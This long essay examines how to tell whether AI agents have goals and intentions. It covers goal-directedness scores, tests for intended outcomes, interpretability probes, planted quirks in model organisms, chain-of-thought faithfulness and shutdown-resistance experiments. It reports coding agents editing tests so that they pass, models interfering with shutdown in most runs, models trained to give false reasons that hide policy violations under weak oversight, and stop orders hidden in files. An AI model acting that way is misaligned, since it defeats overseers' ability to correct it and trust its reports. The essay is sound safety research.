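If the CoinRun agent's training is included, its goal is the coin, as it was on Butlin's account, because training with the coin in other places would have produced a different policy. If its training is left out, the finished program isn't an agent, because it would not adapt to changes in what its moves achieve. Neither answer would lead anyone to predict that the program runs to the end of the level.

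A language-model agent can adapt without further training because it can read that something has changed. If an investigator tells the coding agent that edits to the test file have no effect, and it tries something else, the agent passes this test on its own. The method is still more a guide to designing experiments than a program to run. Tom Everitt, one of the researchers, commented under zac_kenton's AI Alignment Forum post that the work's main value was in clarifying concepts, and that whether practical algorithms existed was almost irrelevant.

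### Scoring how well a goal predicts choices

Everitt later worked on a measure that a computer can calculate, at least in small worlds. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the earlier definition gives only a yes or no, and that the answer can depend on how someone draws the diagram. Kenton and colleagues' procedure needs someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", meaning the settings that control how other variables behave. In the mouse example, it finds an agent only if the diagram has these labels, although the diagrams with and without them describe essentially the same situation.

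The new measure takes a candidate goal and the system's policy, meaning how often it chooses each option in each situation. The researchers construct a range of imaginary goal-seekers that pursue this goal with different levels of success. Each is as random as its level of success allows, because this keeps assumptions beyond the goal to a minimum. The researchers then find the goal-seeker that best predicts the system's choices and calculate how much better its predictions are than random guessing. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, entropy being a measure of randomness.

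Suppose a system has two options and picks the better one 90% of the time. The goal-seeker that best predicts it also picks the better option 90% of the time. The natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the system's actual choice averages 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.325. Random guessing gives each option a probability of 0.5, so its average is ln 0.5, or about −0.693. The score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

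| How often the system picks the better option | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

A score of 0.37 means each choice multiplies the odds in favour of the goal-seeker over a random chooser by about 1.44 on average. After ten choices, the odds would typically be around 40 to 1.

In the last row, a system that picks the worse option nine times out of ten gets the same score as one that picks the better option just as often. This looks wrong, but MacDermott and colleagues reply that such consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. Readers who still object can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

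An investigator who doesn't know the goal can search a set of candidates for the one with the highest score. The researchers tried this on a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top, where a program had to reach a target without falling off. They enlarged the target from one square to four, which made it easier to reach. The score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, but the highest score found in the search stayed between about 32 and 35. The program always headed for the nearest target squares, so the goal of reaching just those squares explained its movements better than the goal the researchers had given it.

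The same comparison could help with the coding agent. Imagine 100 projects in which the agent can repair the code, edit the test or leave both alone. It makes a repair in 55, edits the test in 40 and does neither in 5. A repair makes the code work and the suite pass, whereas an edit only makes the suite pass. On these invented figures, the scores are:

| Candidate goal | Score in nats |
|---|---|
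| Working code | 0.10 |
| A passing test suite | 0.24 |
| Whatever ranking of the three options fits best | 0.25 |

The goal of passing tests explains the record much better than the goal of working code. But a made-up goal explains it best. This goal prefers repairing to editing and editing to doing nothing, because that is the order of how often the agent did each. A goal like this can fit any record. To exclude such goals, MacDermott and colleagues recommend defining goals by the results of actions, such as whether the suite passes, rather than by the actions themselves. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative.

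The score also can't distinguish a goal from the means to it. If a system's actions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as highly for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. A coding agent that wanted to please its user, and could do so only by getting the tests to pass, would score at least as highly for passing the tests as for pleasing the user.

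A score calculated on CoinRun's training levels also could not separate the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level, because the two were the same there. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations tested. They suggest that real goals may be those that keep predicting behaviour when the situation changes, but leave extending the measure to future work. The calculation may also become impractical for large systems, and it requires running different policies in the environment, so an investigator can't do it from a log of past runs alone.

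### Outcomes that would have happened anyway

An act usually has several outcomes, and the agent may have wanted only one of them. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for which outcomes the agent intended. An agent intended to cause an outcome if another act would have been just as good for the agent, had that act been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Someone who waters her plants to make them grow would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends their growth.

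The test separates purposes from side effects. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he wouldn't start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

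To apply this to the edited test, suppose a passing suite is worth 10 to the agent and the effort of making the edit is worth −1. The edit is then worth 9, and leaving the file alone is worth 0. The table shows the value of leaving the file alone under three guarantees.

| What is certain to happen anyway | Value of leaving the file alone | Is it at least 9? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suite will pass | 10 | Yes | The agent intended the suite to pass |
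| Someone else will change the expected value | 10 | Yes | The agent intended the change, as a means |
| The user will believe that the code works | 0 | No | Misleading the user was a side effect |

For an agent that values deceiving the user and doesn't care about the suite, the first conclusion would be "no" and the third "yes". An investigator can therefore use the test to find out whether the false impression was the purpose of the edit or only a by-product.

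Nobody can look up what outcomes are worth to a language model, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that depends only on behaviour. The investigator guarantees the outcome whatever the agent does, and sees whether the agent acts differently. This differs from a devaluation test, which makes the outcome worthless. They prove that the behavioural version agrees with the original if the agent always does what is best for it, whatever the investigator changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

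The guarantee has to leave the failing test visible to the agent. If the investigator makes the suite pass before the agent starts, an agent that edits failing tests out of habit won't edit anything either, because there is no failing test to trigger the habit. It would be better to show the agent the failing test and explain that another program will correct the expected value before the final run. An agent that only wants a passing suite can then leave the file alone, while one acting from habit will probably edit it.

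Sometimes an agent has several reasons for an act, none of which is enough alone. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who wants to help people, look generous and pay less tax, but who would keep her money if donating brought only one of these benefits. Guaranteeing one outcome at a time may therefore not reveal all her reasons. The full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove the reason for the act. But ten possible outcomes can form 1,023 sets, and the researchers admit that checking them all is not feasible.

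They used the test to interpret the CoinRun experiments. When someone puts the coin directly in front of the standard agent, it still runs to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end once a coin is in front of it, so by this test it did intend to get the coin.

They also tested GPT-4 by altering its prompts. When a user thought he was having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it advised him to chew the aspirin. They take this as evidence that the model had intended to get him medical attention.

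In another conversation, the prompt gave the model the goal of getting the user to say "banana" once, and the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana, but continued when he mentioned an apple. When the prompt added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", the model first tried to get him to say "monkey", then "banana". By the test, the model intended him to say both words, with "monkey" as a means to "banana".

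One result shows how the test can mislead. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, and it did. When he added that he already knew how to make C-4, the model refused. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had translated the instructions in order to teach him to make explosives, since it refused once he said he already knew how. A more likely explanation is that the word "C-4" alerted the model to what it was translating. Ward and colleagues consider this, and also the possibility that the model had understood the text all along but the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

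The ambulance example has a similar weakness. A person with an ambulance on the way needs different advice, so a model that had only learned which advice suits which situation would also have changed its answer. The researchers report sample conversations without saying how often each result occurred, so the conversations demonstrate the method but do not measure GPT-4. An investigator testing the coding agent should include some guarantees that ought to make no difference, like the apple.

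### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score describes how well the model someone has chosen fits the system, not a property of the system itself.

One extreme case that MacDermott and colleagues consider is a maze with no cheese. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that is looking for it can't be told apart from one that is wandering. Their measure gives both mice a score of zero. That seems right, provided that nobody reads zero as proof that the mouse has no interest in cheese. They note that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. An investigator can learn more by testing the mouse in a maze that contains cheese.

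Deciding how finely to describe a goal is a harder problem. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to choose between a goal and a slightly more detailed version of it. The coding agent could be trying to pass this test suite, to pass any suite, or to get a message saying everything passed. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the calculations become intractable when agents respond to one another. If two mice are after the same cheese and one moves away from it, the other must work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and the first may be reasoning about the second in the same way. This would make the measures hard to apply to coding agents that share work.

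The calculations above support much of the objection. Adding one rule cut an advantage of 19,683 to 1 down to 2 to 1, and allowing agents to change their minds changed a classification from device to agent. An observer who leaves out the right explanation will get a misleading answer, and no formula can supply it.

A relative measure can still rank the explanations being compared. A car's speed depends on what you measure it against, but two people who use the same reference point should get the same figure. Likewise, two observers who compare "working code" with "a passing suite" on the same 100 projects should both find that the second explains the record better. If they start with different opinions about which is likelier, a long enough record will usually bring them into agreement, as long as the two explanations predict different behaviour. If the predictions are the same, the observers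 can look for a situation where they differ. For instance, to tell whether the agent's goal is to pass the suite or to get a message that it passed, they could let it choose between a real pass with no message and a false message with no pass.

Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions behind them and use them only in suitable settings. An interpretationist loses little by accepting this, because on that view whether a system has a goal depends on how well the goal makes sense of its behaviour. A realist will probably see the scores as indirect evidence about something inside the system. Neither has a reason to ignore a large difference between two scores, but both should ask which explanations the observer left out.

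### High scores for obedience

None of the four calculations shows whose goal the system is pursuing. If the user asks for a test suite that passes, a perfectly obedient tool could get the same results on all four as an agent that itself wanted the tests to pass. GPT-4 met the test for intention when it hinted at bananas, but the researchers had written the goal into the prompt.

Varying the instruction helps with part of the problem. MacDermott and colleagues note that when an agent takes its goal from an instruction, a measure can fully capture its goal-directedness only if it includes that instruction. Suppose the user asks for the test suite to pass in half of the projects and fail in the other half, and the agent can always produce either result. An agent that always obeys scores 0.69 for the goal of obeying and 0 for the goal of passing tests. An agent that always makes the suite pass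 scores 0 for obeying and 0.69 for passing tests.

The second agent clearly isn't following its user, but its developer may still have wanted every suite to pass. We can't tell from any record of the agent's choices whether the developer wanted that.

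## Looking for intentions inside the model

Two coding agents could edit the same tests in the same hundred projects and leave identical records, even though they work differently inside. In one, a failing test activates a state that represents a passing suite, and that state influences every command until the suite passes. In the other, the failure message triggers the edit directly, and nothing in the network represents a passing suite. The agents would behave differently in a project where editing the test doesn't work, but an investigator may not think to try one. Looking inside the networks could reveal the difference without such a project.

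### What an intention-like state has to do

An internal state has to meet three conditions before it can explain an act in the way an intention does:

- It represents the outcome. A state that stands for a passing suite should be active in projects with different files and wording, as long as the agent is trying to get a suite to pass.
- It directs the agent towards the outcome instead of merely predicting it.
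- Altering the state alters the act.

Researchers look for representations with probes, which are small separate programs trained to recover some fact from a network's internal activity alone. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a well-known case, Othello-GPT, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* Its makers trained this language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes, they could then determine from its activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%.

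A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Othello-GPT's activity might have recorded only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules during its own training and used them to work out the board. To rule this out, the researchers changed the activity that represented a square's colour. The model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even when that made them illegal on the real one.

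*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gives another reason for intervening. In the study, 270 models learned to classify strings of brackets from examples that fitted two rules equally well, so a model could either count the brackets or check how they nested. Structures inside the models predicted which rule each would follow on new strings, even when the model didn't rely on those structures to carry out the rule. A structure can therefore predict behavior without causing it, and intervening on the structure helps test whether it is a cause.

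Intervention alone can't distinguish goals from beliefs, because changing a belief also changes what an agent does. If someone removed the coding agent's belief that it could write to the test file, it would probably stop editing the file. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Iwan Williams*, Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, distinguishes the two the same way Jebari and Lundborg do. A belief should fit the world, while an intention should make the world fit it.

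An investigator can apply this to the edited test by showing the agent that the suite still fails after its edit. The state that represents a passing suite should then fade if it is a belief that the suite passes, but stay active and lead to another attempt if it is a goal.

### A rhyme planned in advance

In the preprint *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Williams asks whether language models have anything like intentions. This is hard to answer because the models write text by predicting it. An internal state that represents a later word might be a prediction that the word will appear or a plan to write it.

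His best example comes from research that Anthropic published in 2025. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its model Claude might continue "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that a pattern for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. They could make "rabbit" a likely ending by activating the pattern, or an unlikely one by suppressing it. The pattern also influenced the earlier words in the second line, which had to lead sensibly to "rabbit".

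Williams also considers "function vectors", patterns that represent a whole task. A model that reads "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up" will usually continue with "down". Researchers extracted the pattern for finding opposites. When they inserted it while a model was processing the single word "common", the model answered "rare".

He compares both kinds of pattern with five features that philosophers associate with intentions:

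- Directive function: an intention serves to bring the world into line with it.
- Distance in time: it can concern next summer as well as the next second.
- Abstraction: it can leave details open, as an intention to find a well-paid job does.
- Commitment: it settles a choice between options and resists reconsideration.
- Planning: it leads to further intentions about means and rules out others that conflict with it.

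In the abstract on PhilPeople, Williams calls the result "mixed". The patterns can be abstract and concern words some way ahead, and the rhyme shows something like planning. The evidence of commitment is much weaker. A person may want to spend the same week in Denmark and in Thailand, but normally intends only one trip. In the model, patterns for other rhymes, such as "habit", were active at the same time as "rabbit" and also influenced the line. If the model wrote the poem ten times, it might end seven versions with "rabbit" and the rest with another rhyme.

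Some of this indecision comes from the random draw of each word. If an operator set the software to always choose the most likely word, the poem would end the same way every time, though the competing patterns would still be active. A coding agent's commitment may also come partly from its own text, since a written plan carries over to later commands. An investigator could test how firm this commitment is by waiting until the agent has written its plan, then showing it a simple way to fix the code.

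Williams is also cautious about calling the patterns directive. While a model is still reading a prompt, it isn't producing any text, so a pattern that will later steer its writing may only describe what it has read. And if a pattern's function depends on what training selected it for, then in a model trained only to predict other people's text, steering the model's own writing may be a side effect of the pattern rather than its function. This worry matters less for a coding agent, because its developers also trained it by scoring what it wrote.

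The rabbit pattern is therefore a fairly good candidate for an intention, but it helps the model write a poem that a user asked for. An agent that was only trying to obey might likewise have an internal plan to edit a test.

### Representations are easier to establish than dispositions

To determine whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether the models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

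They argue that language models have internal representations because the models' states meet five conditions that philosophers have proposed: the states must carry information, affect behaviour, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, share a structure with what they represent, and result from some process of selection. For example, researchers have recovered the locations of cities and the dates of events from the internal activity of Llama-2, a model that learned only from text.

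Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence on dispositions to act is inconclusive. Coding agents break a large task into parts, run tests and try again when a plan fails, and this behavior is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and desires. But users set the agents' goals, each session usually starts without any memory of the last, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies instead of a unified set of desires. They consider instability potentially the most serious problem, since a small change in a prompt can change what a model does.

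They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one instance wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may underlie the changing behaviour. But almost anything a model does could count as an attempt to please somebody, so the second reply explains the edited test only if it also predicts something, such as that the agent will stop editing tests for a user who has said she hates it.

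Most of the evidence that these models have internal representations concerns how they represent facts about the world, such as board positions, places and dates. This doesn't show what a model wants, so even if Goldstein and Levinstein are right about representation, they have made a better case for beliefs than for desires. They expect the rest to become clearer because researchers have "perfect internal access" to the models. Researchers can read every number in a model, but they still have to find out what the numbers do.

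### Reading a model's map of a maze

Arghal and colleagues tried to do this with GPT-OSS-20B, the model that sometimes took detours to collect useless keys. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15 and from open floors to mazes. The model chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

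The researchers then trained a probe to read the model's activity just before the model began to reason in writing. The probe correctly identified a square's contents about 70% of the time. It was good at finding the goal, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal, so the map it recovered was blurred. A simpler probe scored 39.1% on grids where the better one scored 75.7%. The model's activity may contain the information in a complicated form, but a more powerful probe can also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from that activity.

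The recovered maps help explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the map. Such a move could be a sensible step by an agent that is mistaken about where things are, even if it looks like wandering from outside. Some of the matches must be luck, since two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal. Overall, the moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the map, at about 87% against 82.5%, so the map was at best a rough copy of whatever the model was using.

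A second probe tested for plans. It predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterward, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly only 7.3% of the time, but guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time. The model seems to have had a faint plan several steps ahead before it wrote any reasoning.

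The evidence that these states direct the model is much weaker. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of its activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced every layer at once, at either the text describing the grid or the point just before the move. Replacing that much is close to giving the model a different grid to read. Replacing one layer at a time had no effect at the points in the prompt where the probes had found the map.

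The study therefore offers good evidence that the model represented its goal and some evidence that it planned a route, but it doesn't establish that the states the probes read caused the moves. Researchers have found stronger causal evidence for simpler choices, for instance by adding emotion patterns that changed which activities a Claude model preferred. The goal in the maze also came from the prompt, so even a successful intervention would not have shown that the goal was the model's own.

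### Finding a goal that researchers planted

A method for finding hidden goals is hard to test when nobody knows what there is to find. Researchers therefore train "model organisms", models with a known peculiarity, and see whether others can discover it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of this kind that Marks and other researchers ran in 2025. Several teams examined a model without knowing which objective its trainers had planted. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. The teams identified it using several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

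The audit shows that investigators can sometimes discover an objective they haven't been told about. Because the trainers knew the answer, they could tell a correct diagnosis from a plausible story, which nobody can do with certainty for the edited test. But success with a planted objective doesn't show how often the same methods would miss an objective that arose on its own, or report one in a model that had none. Researchers would also have to give the teams models with nothing planted in them to estimate how often false alarms occur.

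Researchers typically plant a quirk by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. Szablewski and colleagues suspected that this leaves unusually clear traces, making the quirk too easy to find. To check, they trained 61 small models, each to have one of three quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In one method, they worked the quirk into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards.

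Four internal methods found some quirks much more easily than others, depending on how the researchers had trained the quirks into the models. Quirks worked into the original training were often harder to find. Another 96 models learned their quirks by imitating the answers of a model that already had one, and those quirks were generally much harder to find.

An unplanted goal would probably resemble the quirks that were hard to find, because it would arise during ordinary training, among thousands of other tasks. But the models had only about a billion adjustable numbers each, and larger ones may differ. The quirks were also closer to habits than to goals. A model can mention submarines whenever someone mentions the army without trying to achieve anything, so a tool that finds this trigger hasn't necessarily found an intention.

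### What a stated reason is worth

An investigator who can't look inside an agent can still read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Suppose the coding agent writes "The old expected value is out of date, so I'll update it" and then edits the test. The sentence may describe what led to the edit, or it may just resemble what programmers write before such edits.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about ten facts, so they knew each model's true reasons. Some of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason, some learned to give a false one, and the rest were not trained to give reasons. In one illustration, a model's real rule is to violate a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is high. The model trained to give false reasons instead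 cites the user's lack of authorisation, the complexity of the request and the user's low trust score. An auditor who believed this explanation would not learn that the model violates the policy when monitoring is weak.

Zhong and colleagues gave another language model ten of each model's answers and asked it to predict the rest. When the stated reasons were true, asking the model for its reasons worked at least as well as any tool for looking inside it. When they were false or missing, tools that traced how each fact affected the answer improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other internal methods gave no reliable benefit. According to the researchers, those methods mostly picked up which facts the model was representing rather than which ones decided the answer.

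They also prove a limit on how much any internal tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool provides about the model's answer beyond what the investigator already has from the examples and the stated reason. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 0.1, or ten percentage points. If the model has already explained its whole rule truthfully, I is zero and looking inside adds nothing.

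Even the accurate explanations in this experiment did not cause the answers, because the models answered before explaining. The explanations were accurate because training had taught the models both the rule and a description of it. An accurate explanation can therefore help an investigator predict a model's behavior without being a cause of that behavior.

A chain of thought comes before the act, so it could be a cause of it. Goldstein and Levinstein cite findings that models do better on complex reasoning tasks when they write out the steps. In the maze experiments, the model's next move was also easier to read from its internal activity after it had reasoned. These results suggest that writing out the reasoning contributes to the outcome, but not that the reason a model gives is the reason it acted. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote itself a reminder to measure its blocks again and didn't follow it,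 and some coding agents edit tests after acknowledging that they aren't allowed to.

To find out whether the coding agent's stated reason drives the edit, an investigator can stop the agent before it acts and change the sentence that gives the reason. If the text now reads "The old expected value is correct" and the agent edits the test anyway, the original sentence was probably an excuse. If the agent leaves the test alone, the sentence may have mattered, although the new wording could also have worked as an instruction. Deleting the sentence instead would help to separate these two explanations. A stated reason is only a lead until someone tests it, but one that passes both checks in many projects is fairly good evidence of motive.

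### Whether internal methods are too fragile

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that looking inside models is too fragile a way to discover beliefs, desires or intentions unless researchers ground it in behaviour. Results can depend on the concepts researchers start with. For example, researchers got very different results from probes on Othello-GPT when they trained the probes to look for "my" and "your" squares instead of black and white ones.

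Probes may also fail to distinguish one mental state from another. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of the trial without believing it. Acceptance and belief would both influence what she says in court, so to tell them apart we would have to see what she says elsewhere, or when the stakes change. A probe trained on one set of true and false sentences can't make that comparison.

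Friedman and Duede make a similar point against Williams. People often carry out one plan while keeping another available, and the fallback affects how they go about the first. A traveller may book a refundable ticket because she might have to drive instead. So a second rhyme being active while Claude wrote its line doesn't show that Claude wasn't committed to the first.

This reply explains why alternatives stay active, but not why the model sometimes ends on one of them when nothing has gone wrong with "rabbit". The traveller uses her fallback when the train is cancelled, not on three trips out of ten whether or not it is running. But Friedman and Duede are right that the behaviour of one pattern in one poem can't settle the matter. They want researchers to begin by observing what models do across many kinds of conversation, with different tools and histories. They take research on electric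 fish as their example. Scientists worked out the purpose of one kind of electrical signal only after watching the fish hunt, and this led them to a filtering mechanism in the nervous system that they would otherwise have missed.

The studies of planted quirks and mazes support much of the objection. The same method can find a quirk in one model and miss it in another that behaves almost identically. A probe can also decode a map of the maze from model activity that has no detectable effect on the model's next move.

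But fragility varies from case to case, and researchers can measure it. The pattern for finding opposites worked in many prompts, including ones with no examples. The preference pattern in Gemma-3-27B also worked across characters, though its counterpart in a larger model did not. These experiments changed the context and the internal state together, so the complaint that internal methods ignore context does not apply to them.

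Behavioural evidence also has gaps. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may act differently when it detects that it is being observed. In that case, observing it in more situations may only produce more good behaviour. They don't reject internal methods altogether, and their objection works best as advice about the order in which to use behavioural and internal methods.

For the edited test, an investigator would first use the behavioural experiments to establish that the agent makes suites pass by any available means, not just by changing one file. They would then look for a state that is active in those projects and suppress it in projects unlike the original ones, including some where nobody has asked for passing tests. If the agent stops tampering in all of them but still repairs code as well as before, the state passes List's test for what made the difference. If the tampering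 stops only in the original projects, the investigator has probably found something about those projects and not a goal.

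## Two disputed cases worked through

The programmer's coding agent is imaginary, so it could come with any evidence an investigator might need. In a real case, investigators have only the experiments people have run and the records a company agrees to share. Two such cases have caused a lot of argument. In the first, language models interfered with a program that was about to switch them off. In the second, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some observers thought the machines were following an agenda of their own, and others thought they were tools doing a badly specified job.

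### Models that avoided being switched off

In 2025 the AI safety group Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine it was working on. The model could ask anyway and leave its task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that the three most capable of the 13 models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

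Palisade had not told the models in those runs to accept a shutdown, so it added a request to comply. This cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When Palisade specified that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only after the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority over all others.

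Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that it was unclear which of two instructions the models should follow. For Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they built a similar environment and varied the text given to the model. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro and also tried the last three on o3 and o4-mini.

| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied | o3 and o4-mini complied |
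|---|---|---|
| Maths task, with no advance mention of a shutdown | 7% | – |
| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% | – |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% | 100% |
| Same priority, and a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% | 100% |

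The 7% in the first row looks worse than it is. Palisade counted only successful interference as resistance, whereas DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem straight away. A model that first tried to save its work or submit its answers early therefore failed DeepMind's test. Gemini also sometimes sent no command because it treated this as the way to accept the shutdown. The clarified prompt corrected that mistake and also settled the priority, so the jump from 84% to 100% may have two causes.

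The absence of resistance in 1,000 runs does not prove that the model would never resist. A model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would have about a 5% chance of showing no resistance in 1,000. Google DeepMind accepts that resistance might reappear in a different environment.

DeepMind makes Gemini, so outside confirmation is useful. A participant in one of BlueDot's one-week AI safety projects used Palisade's code to run o4-mini 100 times under each of two sets of instructions. With a system prompt that already asked it to allow the shutdown, the model resisted in about 15% of runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger experiment. With prompts modelled on DeepMind's, it never resisted. The project covered only one model, but it used Palisade's measure, so DeepMind's stricter way of counting can't explain the difference.

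### What the change of wording separates

The models may have been trying to finish their task, may have had a drive to survive, or may have misunderstood what the user wanted. These explanations predict different results.

| Change | Trying to finish the task | Drive to survive | Misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the shutdown above the task | Complies, if it takes its priorities from the user | Still resists, unless obedience is stronger | Complies |
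| Add that the model faces a wipe and replacement | No difference | Resists more | No difference |
| Send the shutdown after the task is done | Complies | Resists | Complies |

DeepMind's results match the first and last columns. The bottom row is the most informative because that version kept the original instructions and never told the model to put shutdown first. A model that wanted to stay on for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist shutdown after the maths as during it.

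It is harder to tell whether a model interferes with a shutdown to finish its task or because it misunderstands what the user wants. In the version with an advance warning, Gemini failed to comply in about 160 runs. In its written reasoning, it always mentioned completing the task or saving its progress, and in 89% of those runs it also wondered whether the shutdown was part of the real challenge. A model that takes the shutdown for a puzzle may interfere because it thinks the user wants it to. To test this, researchers could tell the model that the shutdown isn't a puzzle, without saying which instruction comes first. If it still interfered, it would probably be trying to finish the task.

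A model's compliance with a clear order does not show that it has no wish to keep running. Thorstad describes his dog picking up something disgusting on a walk and dropping it when told to. The dog would have preferred to eat it, but not after his owner asked him to let go. A commenter under DeepMind's post similarly objected that the models may recognise that staying on helps with almost any goal, but care more about following explicit instructions.

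One of the researchers replied that a model may avoid shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task, or because training has given the model a general tendency to preserve itself. He thought the first explanation was enough to account for the results, though they did not rule out the second. The commenter answered that the first was what worried him, since a more capable model would find more tasks for which staying on is useful.

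They disagree less about the explanation than about how reassuring it is. If a model stays on only as a means to finish its maths, it should stop trying to stay on once the maths is done, as it did in DeepMind's test. Langosco and colleagues' agent, by contrast, kept collecting keys that it no longer needed for opening chests. Behaviour that is only a means can still be dangerous, but an operator can do more about it than about an appetite, by changing the task or saying clearly when to stop.

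### Newer shutdown tests

Later researchers have tested models on more ordinary work than a maths quiz. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took records of agents working on software, inserted a request to stop at various points, and gave each record to a model to see what it would do next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 trials, the seven models tested failed to comply 0.8% and 3.6% of the time on two sets of benchmark tasks, and 1.4% of the time on recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on one benchmark, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3% on any of the three.

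Without the signature check, the rates were much higher. On one benchmark, Qwen's rate rose from 11.7% to 47.5% and Fable 5's from 0% to 23.0%. Some of this may be sensible caution, since an agent that ignores an unsigned message may be protecting its user's work from a prank. When Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorised stop requests in files the models had to read, Fable 5 obeyed one of 32 and Qwen none. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a good record on genuine requests, obeyed 26.

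The wording of the requests gives some evidence about motive. In the developer sessions, models disregarded a polite request to stop working 2.7% of the time, but disregarded a human overseer's order to terminate immediately only 0.4% of the time. If they had been afraid of termination, we would expect the reverse. But the pattern varied between datasets, and on one benchmark models disregarded the announcement of a scheduled shutdown most often, 6.4% of the time.

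Models complied most reliably when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task. This resembles a devaluation test, since cancelling the task makes finishing it worthless. But the message didn't mention terminating the model, so a drive to survive would lead to the same result. Cancelling the task and announcing the termination in the same message would be more informative.

The reasons the models gave mostly concerned their work or the request itself. In the developer sessions, 25.8% of non-compliant responses put the task first and 20.7% called the request suspicious. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that contained an order to stop as a reason to hurry. On one benchmark, though, over half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason, and the model may simply have continued its routine, as an overtrained rat keeps pressing the lever. A separate model labeled the reasons,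 and Biyani and colleagues don't treat the labels as proof of motive. They tested only goals given to the models in the conversation, so a hidden goal from training could produce different results.

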